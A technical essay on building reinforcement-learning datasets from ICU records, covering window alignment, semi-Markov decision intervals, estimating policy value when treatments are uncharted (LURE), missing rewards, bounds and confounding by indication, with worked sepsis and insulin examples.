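The eight readings between 08:00 and 12:00 average 71, above the guideline's initial target of 65. Researchers who take both the state and the action from this window get the row "normal pressure, vasopressor given". But the doctor decided to give the drug when the patient's pressure was 54, and the average is normal mainly because the drug worked.

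Errors of this kind don't cancel out over many patients, because the patients who respond to the drug are the ones who are no longer counted in the low-pressure state. Suppose blood pressure falls early in a window in 150 equally ill patients, and doctors give 100 of them a vasopressor. In 60 of the treated patients, pressure recovers fast enough to make the window's average normal, and 6 of them die. In the other 40, pressure stays low, and 20 of them die. The 50 untreated patients have low pressure throughout, and 18 of them die.

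| | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| All patients whose pressure fell | 26 of 100 (26%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Rows labelled "low pressure" | 20 of 40 (50%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The drug lowers mortality by 10 percentage points, but in the low-pressure rows it appears to raise mortality by 14 points. The 60 quick responders are instead in the normal-pressure rows, where an algorithm compares them with patients whose pressure never fell. Those patients were probably less ill to begin with, so the drug can look harmful in that state too.

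### Moving the treatment by one window

The state summarises a time window up to its end, but the doctors chose the action earlier in that window. In *Off by a beat*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch in about 80% of sepsis papers, and over- or undertreatment in nearly half of the states. Frost and colleagues call it look-ahead bias, because any measurement taken after a treatment starts already reflects its effect. A policy built on such states also needs information that nobody has at the bedside, such as the average blood pressure for 08:00 to 12:00 when it is only 08:40.

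The remedy is to shift the action index by one step. Write $o_k$ for the summary of window $k$ and $u_k$ for the treatment in that window. The two ways of building a row are:

$$\text{same window: } (o_k,\; u_k,\; o_{k+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{shifted: } (o_k,\; u_{k+1},\; o_{k+1})$$

In the shifted row, the state ends before the treatment begins. Sun and Tang build their data this way, and the earlier worked conversion used the same method. A doctor could use the resulting policy, because at noon it takes the data up to noon and recommends a dose for the next four hours. The shift requires no new data, but it removes one row per patient because the treatment in the first window has no earlier state to go with it. In sepsis, those first hours of treatment may matter most.

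### How the shift turns a trigger into a result

For the patient above, the shifted row has a pressure of 72 (from 04:00 to 08:00), a vasopressor, and then a pressure of 71. The row still pairs a normal pressure with a vasopressor, and the reading of 54 has moved from the state to the outcome.

The problem gets worse if the doctors try fluid first. Suppose the patient's pressure is 70 at 08:00, 56 at 09:00, 54 at 10:00 and 52 at 11:00. The nurse starts a vasopressor at 11:15, and by 11:45 the pressure is 68. The average for the window is 60. In the shifted row, the patient receives the vasopressor when her pressure is 72, and it then drops to 60. The drug appears to have lowered her pressure by 12, when it actually raised it by 16 in half an hour.

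To find out how often this happens, Frost and colleagues analysed 12,238 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV who were on continuous insulin infusions. Insulin suits the question because staff adjust it in response to one easily identified measurement, blood glucose. The team found 39,342 pairs in which a glucose reading above 10.0 mmol/L preceded an increase in the insulin rate, with a median gap of 14 minutes. In another 2,049 pairs, staff reduced or stopped the insulin after a reading below 3.9 mmol/L, with a median gap of 8 minutes. The team then divided the records into windows of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours and applied the shift.

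If a glucose reading and the insulin change it prompted fall in the same window, the shift makes the reading look like a result of the change. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and the share rose with window length. A high share is unsurprising because, if window boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance (1 − 14/60) of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window. Windows would have to be shorter than 28 minutes to split most such pairs.

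A reversed pair does not always mislead an algorithm. If glucose was already high in the previous window, the state still contains a good reason to raise the insulin. The share of seriously misleading rows may therefore be much lower than the 70% of pairs whose order is reversed. But the averages also hid many episodes of high or low glucose entirely, and windows often merged two or more insulin adjustments into one action.

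Pairing states and treatments within the same window puts the treatment's result into the state, while the shift puts the treatment's trigger into the outcome. I think the first fault is worse, because only the shifted version gives a rule that doctors could follow in real time.

 Neither version puts the reading of 54 where it belongs, as the reason for the drug.

### Why a larger database does not help

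In *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, Schulam and Saria (2018) simulated a system in which an action became more likely when recent readings were low. They fitted models to the same data after averaging the readings over 1, 10, 20 or 25 time steps. The models with windows of 20 and 25 steps gave the action's effect the wrong sign. These models still had the exact timing of every action, so averaging the readings was enough to cause the reversal. When the actions did not depend on the readings, all the models were accurate. The bias therefore arises when the windows are coarse and the decision-maker responds to what happens inside them, as is generally the case in ICU data.

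Averaging can make patients look the same when doctors would treat them differently. Suppose one patient's blood pressure rises steadily from 54 to 78 over four hours while another's falls steadily from 78 to 54. Both average 66, but doctors might give a vasopressor to 10% of patients like the first and 90% of patients like the second.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove when such a merger does damage, for the case of a single decision. For a patient history $h$ and an action $a$, let $\mu(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the doctors choose the action and $\pi(a \mid h)$ the probability that the target policy does. The weight of that history is

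$$w(h,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\mu(a \mid h)}$$

The merged data are guaranteed to determine the policy's value only if, for each action, all the histories in a merged record have the same weight. The doctors' own practice meets this condition because every weight is 1, so the merged data are enough to evaluate it. A policy that treats half of each group does not, because its weight for the vasopressor is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the rising patients and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the falling ones. Two hospitals could therefore produce identical merged data even if this policy would have different results in each, and collecting data from more patients would not make it possible to distinguish them.

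### A trial on virtual patients

Hospital records can show that rows are misleading, but not how much worse a patient would fare under a policy learned from them. For that, Frost and colleagues turned to 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The patients come from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The experiment had four steps:

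1. The team trained a program to control glucose by trial and error in the simulator and kept a version with 70–80% of its best performance. This stand-in for a competent clinician left room for improvement. It chose an insulin rate at random intervals of between 10 minutes and 2 hours.
2. They recorded 10 million transitions and prepared the data in several ways. One dataset kept the natural intervals. An interpolated one treated every 10 minutes as a separate decision, so that a rate held for an hour became six decisions. Two others used windows of 2 and 4 hours, with the one-window shift.
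3. They trained three algorithms on each dataset, 50 times each. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded decisions. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning look for better ones while staying close to the actions in the data.
4. They let the finished policies treat six virtual patients whom they had kept out of the training.

With natural intervals, both Q-learning algorithms clearly outperformed the clinician stand-in. Results were worse with interpolated data, worse again with 2-hour windows, and worst with 4-hour windows. Every policy learned from 4-hour windows did worse than the program that had generated the data, and some did 60% worse than policies learned from the natural intervals. Of the resampled data, only the interpolated data led to any improvement on the stand-in, and that improvement was modest and occurred only with implicit Q-learning.

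The windowed datasets already included the shift, so it does not prevent this damage. The team did not try pairing states and actions from the same window, so it is unclear which alignment leads to worse treatment.

Interpolation keeps events in order, but a policy learned from interpolated data is trained to adjust the dose every 10 minutes, so it may choose a rate that is dangerous if it runs for two hours. These policies also performed disappointingly when they could adjust the dose frequently. Frost and colleagues suspect that making twelve 10-minute decisions instead of one two-hour decision gives a policy more chances to drift into situations that the data do not cover.

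The team then checked whether an evaluation from records would have revealed the problem. They used *fitted Q evaluation*, which estimates the future reward of each state-action pair by repeated regression. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for the natural and interpolated data, but for the windowed data it predicted 1.5 to 3 times the returns that the policies achieved. The policy and its evaluation were both based on the same misleading rows, so the evaluation shared the policy's errors. A hospital relying on this evaluation could start a trial of a policy that performs worse than its doctors.

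It is unclear how much of this applies to sepsis. The simulated intervals did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real staff act faster when a patient deteriorates. The average interval was 65 minutes, so a 4-hour window combined nearly four decisions. The loss would presumably be smaller for an infusion that runs unchanged all night. All three algorithms were also *model-free*, meaning that, unlike the AI Clinician, they do not first estimate transition probabilities. But the team found very similar results in a simple navigation game, so the problem is not limited to insulin.

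### Keeping the natural intervals

The alternative is to start a new row whenever someone makes a decision, and to record how long that decision lasted. A *semi-Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process in which the time between decisions can vary. The Bellman equation needs only a small change:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho + \gamma^{\tau} \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the time until the next decision, and $\rho$ is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. The discount now depends on elapsed time instead of the number of rows. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 per hour, the equation multiplies the value of the next state by 0.985 if the next decision comes after 90 minutes and by 0.941 if it comes after six hours.

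For the patient whose drip started at 08:40, the three methods give these rows:

| Method | Pressure in the state | Action | Pressure in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | 71 | Vasopressor | 75 |
| Shifted by one window | 72 | Vasopressor | 71 |
| Natural interval (90 minutes) | 54 | Vasopressor | 75 |

Only the last row shows a doctor treating low pressure and the pressure recovering.

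In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted three standard offline algorithms in this way. In a simple simulated environment with varying intervals, the adapted algorithms learned the best policy and the originals did not. They report similar results for trial data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust at irregularly spaced clinic visits. Yet only one of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

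The equation needs the reward collected between decisions, but in the warfarin data nobody measured the patients between visits. Fatemi and colleagues filled the gap by interpolating linearly from one visit to the next. A sepsis model that gives a reward only for survival or death avoids this problem. Even then, a policy cannot interrupt a treatment between decisions if the data contain no observations from that time.

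The hardest part of using ICU records may be identifying treatment decisions. The simulator marked each one, but a hospital database mostly records changes. A doctor who sees a patient's blood pressure falling and decides to wait often leaves no entry. If researchers create a row only when a dose changes, the training data omit the times when doctors deliberately left the dose unchanged. Creating a row for every new reading instead adds decisions that nobody made, much as interpolation does.

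Natural intervals also depend on accurate timestamps. Suppose the nurse starts the drip at 08:40 but charts the start as 09:30, as can happen when staff record emergency treatment afterwards. The last pressure before the charted start is then 74 instead of 54, and the row again shows a vasopressor for a patient with normal pressure. The delay would not affect a four-hour window from 08:00 to 12:00, which contains both times. If window boundaries fall at random, a 50-minute delay moves the start of a treatment into another window 83% of the time with one-hour windows and 21% of the time with four-hour windows.

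### Shorter or longer windows

Researchers who keep time steps equal still have to choose their length. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 ICU stays from MIMIC-III. They scaled the fluid bands to the step length and learned policies with batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out actions that doctors rarely chose in similar states. They tested each policy on data divided at every step length to make the comparison fair. For instance, they repeated a 4-hour action four times on the 1-hour data.

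The scores below come from importance sampling, on a scale where 100 means every patient survives. The doctors' score is 94.1. The test set has roughly 2,750 patients, and the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision.

| Step used for learning | Score on 1-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Score on 4-hour data (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
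|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 h | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 h | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 h | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned with 1- and 2-hour steps had the best and most stable performance overall. They set aside the 4-hour policy's score of 97.6 as unreliable because it rests on the equivalent of only 26 patients. But all the intervals in each column overlap, and on the 4-hour data the scores are almost identical. The policies in the table used a nearest-neighbour model of the doctors' behaviour, and the ranking changed when the team used a neural network instead during learning. The results give little reason to prefer 4-hour steps, but they don't show that shorter ones save lives. The scores are also estimates from windowed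 records, the kind of data on which Frost and colleagues found fitted Q evaluation far too optimistic.

Longer steps do have a statistical advantage. The policy learned with 1-hour steps had an effective sample size of 48 when evaluated on 1-hour data and 341 on 8-hour data. With fewer decisions per patient, a policy has fewer chances to depart from what the doctors did, so more of the recorded patients remain useful for evaluating it. Sun and Tang's model of the doctors' choices was also most accurate with 4-hour steps.

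Longer windows also make the table more complete. If a patient has a blood test every six hours, only one in six 1-hour windows contains a fresh result, compared with two in three 4-hour windows. Researchers must fill the rest with old values or guesses. Longer windows can also compensate for patchy charting of an infusion, though not for a treatment that the record omits entirely. If the record shows a vasopressor during only two of the four hours in which it ran, two of the four 1-hour labels are wrong, but the 4-hour label still correctly shows that the patient received the drug.

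Aggregating data over longer periods fills gaps in the table, but it can also remove information about why doctors acted. Zhang and colleagues used 24-hour steps for their steroid policy and aggregated glucose and other measurements over each day. Steroids can raise glucose within hours, so if researchers pair a day's state with the same day's dose, the state may already reflect the drug's side effects. If they pair it with the next day's dose, a patient who deteriorates in the morning and receives a steroid later that day will appear to have deteriorated after receiving the drug.

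## Estimating value when the true treatment is hidden

If nobody charted a treatment, researchers using old databases can't know for certain which patients received it, even with accurate timing. They can still sometimes estimate a policy's value if other information in the record is related to the treatment in the right way.

### What identification means

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. If two values would fit that data equally well, adding more patients will not show which is right.

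The action labels alone do not identify how many patients doctors treated. Suppose the records show a vasopressor for 35% of patients in a given state. Doctors may have treated 35% of them and staff charted every case, or doctors may have treated 50% and staff did not chart 30% of those treatments.

Two further clues, taken together, can distinguish these cases. One is blood pressure, which in the earlier example recovers in 60% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. Suppose the other is a blood test that improves in 70% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones, and that the two improvements are unrelated among patients who received the same treatment. If the record is complete, 6% of the patients labelled "untreated" improve on both (20% × 30%). If the record omits 30% of treatments, pressure recovers in 29% of this group, as before, and the blood test improves in 39%. If the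 two improvements were unrelated within the group, 11.5% of patients would have both, but 14.3% do because the hidden treated patients tend to improve on both, and this excess is a sign that the group includes both treated and untreated patients.

Researchers don't need to know any of these percentages in advance. Three yes-or-no clues have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers because they must add up to 100%. There are also seven unknowns: the share of patients treated, and the frequency of each clue with and without the drug. The data therefore generally determine everything except which of the two groups was treated. Two clues would not be enough, because they would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

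*Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2024) uses this approach for a single decision. Its three clues are the outcome, an error-prone measurement of the treatment, and a *proxy*, meaning any other variable related to the treatment. In a study of mask-wearing, for example, the measurement could be self-reported mask use and the proxy could be recent mask purchases. *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (2026) uses three proxies in a similar way when the outcome is hidden.

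### The next state as a clue

In July 2026, Bian and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of decisions with a method called LURE (Learning from the Unseen: Robust Estimator). Each row of their data contains the state $S$, the action label $\tilde{A}$, the reward $R$ and the next state $S'$, but never the true action $A$. Because a patient's next state depends on the treatment she received, $S'$ can serve as the proxy, and researchers don't need another variable. LURE estimates the value of a policy that governs the treatments patients actually receive, rather than those recorded in their charts.

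The method rests on four assumptions, in addition to the usual one that doctors' choices depend only on the state.

*Coverage* means that, in each state, doctors sometimes took every action that the target policy would take there. Counting labels is not a reliable check on coverage because labels can be false. In the earlier example, every patient in the severe state received a vasopressor, so researchers cannot evaluate a policy of withholding the drug there, whatever correction they use. The 50 false "untreated" labels make it look as though they can.

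*Relevance* means that the treatment affects the label, the reward and the next state, whatever the present state. Vasopressors raise blood pressure quickly, so the next pressure is often a good clue to whether they were given, but a small bag of fluid may not detectably change a four-hour average. If only survival is rewarded, as in the AI Clinician, nearly every row has a reward of zero whether or not the patient was on the drug, so the reward is almost useless as a clue to the treatment. A drug with no effect also breaks the assumption, although Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out that researchers can test for this in their single-decision setting, because the outcome would then be unrelated to both the label and the proxy.

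*Conditional independence* is the hardest condition to satisfy. Among patients in the same state who truly received the same treatment, the label, the reward and the next state must be unrelated to one another. The condition can hold even if staff chart less carefully for sicker patients, as long as the state fully describes how sick they are.

But suppose 1,000 patients in the same state receive a vasopressor, and 200 of them start bleeding internally, which the state does not yet reflect. Their blood pressure falls. In the rush to help them, nurses leave the vasopressor out of 120 of their charts, compared with 80 of the other 800. Bleeding patients then make up 60% of those with a missing entry and 10% of those with a correct one. LURE treats an "untreated" label followed by a fall in pressure as strong evidence that the patient had no drug, so it would count many of these bleeding patients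 as untreated and exaggerate the drug's benefit.

The *surrogate* assumption is that the label is better than chance. In every state $s$, a treated patient must be less likely than an untreated one to have the label "untreated", which is 0 here:

$$\Pr(\tilde{A}=0 \mid A=1, S=s) < \Pr(\tilde{A}=0 \mid A=0, S=s)$$

If omissions are the only errors, this holds wherever staff record at least some treatments. It fails in the 56 eICU hospitals with no infusion data, where every patient would be labelled "untreated". Pooling these hospitals with others doesn't solve the problem. Unless the state includes the hospital, charting quality then depends on something outside the state, and conditional independence fails if outcomes also differ between hospitals.

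When all four assumptions hold, Bian and colleagues prove that the data identify the policy's value. Part of the proof recovers the true treatment rate from the labels. Let $h$ be the share of treated patients with the label "treated", and $f$ the share of untreated patients with that label. Both can vary with the state, and the three clues determine them. Then

$$\Pr(A=1 \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(\tilde{A}=1 \mid s) - f}{h - f}$$

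In the example above, $h$ is 0.7 and $f$ is 0, so a recorded rate of 35% means that doctors treated 50%.

### The estimation loop

With dozens of state variables, researchers can't simply count combinations of clues. Bian and colleagues use a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the models that depend on them:

1. Give each row a starting probability for each true action, such as 80% for the action on the label and 20% for the other.
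2. Refit the models with these probabilities as weights. A row with an 80% probability of treatment counts as 0.8 of a treated patient and 0.2 of an untreated one. The models describe how often doctors treat in each state, how often the label is right, and which rewards and next states follow each action.
3. Use the new models to update each row's probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.
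5. Decide which group is "treated". The loop sorts rows into two components with arbitrary numbers, and the team calls the one with more "treated" labels on average the treated component. A wrong choice would swap the estimates for always treating and never treating.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. The probability of action $a$ is proportional to the product of four terms:

$$b(a \mid S)\;\mu(\tilde{A} \mid S,a)\;h(R \mid S,a)\;q(S' \mid S,a)$$

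These are the probabilities of the doctors choosing $a$, and of the label, reward and next state that followed. Suppose the blood test is the reward, and a patient labelled "untreated" improved on both pressure and the blood test. With the percentages above, the product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.063 if she received the drug and 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.030 if she did not. The probability that she received it is therefore 0.063/0.093, or 68%. For a patient with the same label who improved on neither, the probability is 6%.

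This is close to the mistake of relabelling patients as treated because they improved. LURE can avoid it by using the pattern of all three clues to estimate how strongly improvement depends on treatment, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

After the loop ends, the team uses the probabilities as weights in fitted Q evaluation. They also estimate how much more often the target policy would produce each state-action pair than the doctors did. They combine this ratio with the results of fitted Q evaluation in a *multiply robust* estimator, an extension of doubly robust estimation that remains accurate in large samples even if some of the fitted models are wrong. This protection may be weaker in practice because the loop fits every model with the same probabilities. A poor model of the next state distorts those probabilities, which then distort the other models.

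### Tests with known answers

Bian and colleagues first tested LURE in three simulated environments: one with three states, one with two continuous measurements, and CartPole, a game in which a moving cart balances a pole. Each dataset had 50 histories of 50 steps. They flipped 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the action labels at random and compared LURE with five standard methods that treat the labels as correct.

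The standard methods were biased in all three environments. Their bias grew with the error rate in the first two and stayed fairly stable in CartPole. LURE's estimates centred on the true value, and its 95% confidence intervals contained that value in 91% to 98% of runs:

| Wrong labels | Three states | Continuous measurements | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 98% | 95% | 96% |
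| 20% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 30% | 96% | 91% | 94% |

The team built the environments to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the results show that it works when those assumptions hold. In CartPole, for example, they changed the rules so that one of the two actions added 0.8 to the reward and to every component of the next state, which made the hidden action easier to infer. The label errors were also unrelated to the state and equally common in both directions. In an ICU, omissions may be far more common than false entries and may depend on the patient's condition. The theory allows error rates to vary with the state, but these simulations did not test that.

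### Three fluid policies in MIMIC-III

The team then applied LURE to 500 ICU stays of sepsis patients, each with complete data for 20 decision stages. The action was whether the patient received intravenous fluid, and the state had 46 variables. The outcome was the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4, with lower values being better. They compared three policies: always give fluid, never give it, and give it only when the SOFA score is at least 3.

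| Policy | Labels taken as correct (95% interval) | LURE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fluid | 66.3 (63.8–68.8) | 62.1 (60.2–64.0) |
| Fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.9 (64.3–69.6) | 65.9 (64.3–67.5) |
| Never fluid | 67.2 (62.4–71.9) | 68.6 (67.0–70.2) |

These figures are discounted totals over an unlimited number of steps. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the weights add up to 10, so dividing by 10 gives an average score per step. Before the correction, the averages for always and never giving fluid differ by less than 0.1 points, and all the intervals overlap. After the correction, the averages differ by about 0.65 points, and the interval for always giving fluid no longer overlaps with the other two. The gap between it and the interval for the SOFA-based policy is only 0.26 on the table's scale, and the intervals for the other two policies still overlap slightly.

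Nobody knows which of these patients received uncharted fluid, so the new ranking could come from removing a bias or from a failed assumption. It therefore does not prove that always giving fluid is best. The intervals also became narrower, most of all for the no-fluid policy, although uncertainty about the treatment should normally widen them.

The relevance and conditional independence assumptions are doubtful here. If the reward is the SOFA score at the moment of decision, it is already part of the state and fluid given later cannot affect it, so relevance fails. If the reward is the next SOFA score, it comes from the same kind of physiological and laboratory values as the next state, so the two are related even among patients with the same treatment, and conditional independence fails.

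The estimated value also depends on which patients are included. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 72% of the patients in its MIMIC-III sepsis data lacked a complete treatment history because they died or left the ICU early. An analysis of only complete stays leaves out patients who died quickly despite the fluid and patients who recovered quickly, including any who recovered because of it.

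A yes-or-no action also doesn't record dose, so 50 ml and 2 litres both count as "fluid". *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments* (2023), an earlier study with the same first author, divided MIMIC-III patients by whether their dose was above the median. Always giving a high dose came out worst, with an average SOFA score of 7.26, compared with 6.85 for always giving a low dose and 6.51 for giving a high dose only to patients with a score of at least 11. That study assumed the labels were correct and used five patient variables. The two results may be compatible, because a moderate amount of fluid could be better than either none or a lot. But a doctor who read them as advice on whether to give more or less fluid would get opposite recommendations.

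Bian and colleagues describe an extension to more than two actions, but it needs much more informative clues. With 25 dose combinations, the reward and the next state must each vary enough to distinguish all 25, and a reward that can only be −100, 0 or +100 can distinguish at most three. Researchers must also be able to match each hidden group to its action. They can do this if, for instance, the correct label is the most common one for every true action, but that condition fails in the earlier example, where half the high-dose patients had the label "low dose".

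### Missing rewards and missing measurements

Several related methods deal with other gaps in the data. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) consider rewards that are missing not at random, as when patients who feel worse skip a questionnaire, in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*. Like LURE, their method uses the next state, but it has the advantage that some rewards are recorded, so researchers can learn from those rows how the reward relates to the next state.

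An invented example shows how this works. Of 1,000 patients, 500 improve (reward 1) and 500 do not (reward 0). Staff record the reward for 400 of those who improve and 200 of the others, so the average recorded reward is 0.67 instead of 0.50. Blood pressure later recovers in 80% of those who improved and 30% of those who did not, whether or not staff recorded the reward. Wei and colleagues look for a *bridge function*, a number for each next state that averages out to the true reward. Here it is 1.4 if pressure recovers and −0.6 if it does not:

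$$0.8 \times 1.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.3 \times 1.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0$$

Among the 400 patients without a recorded reward, pressure recovers in 170 and does not in the other 230. Their filled-in rewards add up to 170 × 1.4 − 230 × 0.6 = 100, which equals the number of these 400 patients who improved. Predicting the missing rewards from recorded patients with the same next state would give an overall average of 0.63, because those recorded patients are disproportionately the ones who improved.

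Wei and colleagues tested the method on 13,943 MIMIC-III sepsis patients by deleting 20% to 80% of known rewards and comparing the result with an estimate from the full data. Their method had the lowest bias at every rate of deletion. But the test was easier than most real cases because the reward was the fall in SOFA score from one step to the next, and the state included that score. Subtracting consecutive scores would therefore recover every deleted reward.

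Wang and colleagues correct for patients who drop out of the data. They give more weight to patients who stayed despite a high chance of leaving, so that they represent similar patients who left. In simulations where higher rewards made dropout more likely, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 patients but 82% with 1,000, because the larger sample produced a narrower interval around the wrong value. The weighted intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. In the sepsis data, the correction made little difference, raising the estimated value of the doctors' practice from 2.36 to 2.38, with a standard error of about 0.33.

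Missing measurements can be informative, because doctors order more tests when they are worried. Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019), in *Missingness as Stability*, studied 8,983 ICU patients on the blood thinner heparin. When a related clotting test was missing, clotting time typically changed by 27 seconds between the readings before and after, compared with 35 seconds when the test was present. Adding a "was missing" flag to the state for each variable consistently improved the learned policy's estimated value, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

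*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) builds a state from the timing and frequency of both measurements and clinical notes. On MIMIC-III, fitted Q evaluation gave its policy a value of 0.679, compared with 0.528 for the doctors. The state also tracks past treatments, so a vasopressor missing from the record would make both the state and the action label wrong.

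| Method | What it repairs | What it takes as correct |
|---|---|---|
| LURE (Bian and colleagues) | Wrong action labels | States and rewards |
| Wei and colleagues | Missing rewards | States and action labels |
| Wang and colleagues | Histories that end early | Everything recorded before the patient left |
| Fleming and colleagues; Liang and colleagues | States with gaps in the measurements | Action labels and rewards |

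Hospital data can have all these problems at once, and the corrections cannot simply be combined, because LURE needs the rewards to recover the actions, while the method of Wei and colleagues needs correct actions to recover the rewards.

### When the data do not identify the answer

If the assumptions behind a correction are implausible, researchers can still report a range of answers. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) distinguishes two ways to do this. *Bounds* give every answer consistent with the data under minimal assumptions. A *sensitivity analysis* adds an untestable assumption that yields a single answer, then varies the assumption to see how much the answer changes.

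*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) derives bounds from a cap on how many labels are wrong. A similar calculation works for the earlier example in which selective omission made a beneficial drug look harmful. The record showed 200 deaths among 680 "treated" patients and 300 among 1,320 "untreated" ones. Suppose every recorded treatment is real, but up to some share of the "untreated" patients also received the drug. The extremes occur if all of those patients survived or all of them died:

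| Most "untreated" patients who could have received the drug | Lowest possible effect on mortality (points) | Highest possible effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +6.7 | +6.7 |
| 5% | +2.9 | +17.0 |
| 10% | −0.6 | +26.7 |
| 20% | −7.2 | +45.7 |

With a cap of 10%, the data no longer show whether the drug helps or harms. If the cap is too low, the range can also exclude the true effect. In that example, 24% of the "untreated" patients had received the drug, and the true effect of −10 points lies outside even the widest range in the table. A bedside audit of similar patients is a much better basis for the cap than a guess.

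Extra information can narrow the range. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (Ban, Kédagni and Acerenza, 2021) uses an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through its influence on the treatment. The resulting bounds are tighter than earlier ones, and under some conditions they show whether a treatment helps or harms even when the size of the effect can't be determined. In an ICU, the instrument might be which doctor is on duty, if the doctors differ in how readily they give vasopressors and in nothing else that affects survival.

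The range usually widens over several decisions, for the same reason that the error in a single estimate grows. In the earlier blood-pressure example, if up to 10% of "untreated" patients actually received the drug, the recovery rate without it lies between 21% and 32% for one window (an 11-point range) and between 51% and 69% for three (an 18-point range). *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) robustly evaluates sepsis care over many steps in MIMIC-III, but it addresses information that guided the doctors and was never recorded in the database, rather than wrong labels.

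For LURE, a sensitivity analysis should focus on the assumption of conditional independence. A team could assume that staff are twice as likely to leave a treatment out of the chart when the patient is about to deteriorate, rerun the loop under that assumption, and then try a factor of three. The intervals for two of the fluid policies are only 0.26 apart, so even a weak link between charting and deterioration might make them overlap again.

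## When the label is right but the comparison is unfair

Even if every chart is complete and every action label is correct, comparing treated with untreated patients can mislead, because doctors choose whom to treat. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines *confounding by indication* as what occurs when the reason for giving a treatment, such as the severity of the illness, also affects the outcome. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, reasons for withholding a treatment can distort the comparison too. In sepsis, the sickest patients may receive fluids earliest and still do worst. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that an analysis could then link early fluids with bad outcomes.

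### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a drug prevents one in five deaths in both severe and mild illness. Doctors give it to 800 of 1,000 severely ill patients and 200 of 1,000 mildly ill ones.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mild illness | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All patients | 336 of 1,000 (33.6%) | 180 of 1,000 (18.0%) |

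The drug lowers mortality in both rows, but in the totals it appears to nearly double mortality. Every entry is correct, so better charting would not fix this. Comparing patients of equal severity and then averaging the two results corrects the comparison, giving 24% mortality with the drug and 30% without.

That adjustment does not correct misclassification. If staff fail to record a random 30% of treatments, the adjusted estimate of the benefit is 3.2 percentage points instead of 6, because the records don't show which "untreated" patients had the drug.

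Adjustment also depends on how well researchers can measure severity. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues tested this in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* (2015), using simulated studies of ventilated ICU patients. In their milder scenario, doctors treated 30% of patients with a 15% risk of death and 60% of those with a 75% risk. Without adjustment, a treatment that cut the median patient's risk from 35% to 24% seemed to have no effect. In a scenario with stronger confounding, it seemed to raise the odds of death by 60%.

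The team then adjusted for severity with scores of varying accuracy. They measured accuracy as the chance that a score ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With a score of 0.70, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients found significant harm from a treatment that had no effect, even in the milder scenario. With 10,000 patients, the share quickly rose to 100% as the score became less accurate, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias.

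Scores of about 0.76 generally prevented the error, but it took 0.85 in a population where most patients were clearly going to live or clearly going to die. Established ICU scores reach 0.81 to 0.89 in general ICU populations but do less well in some groups of patients.

### An assumption about every decision

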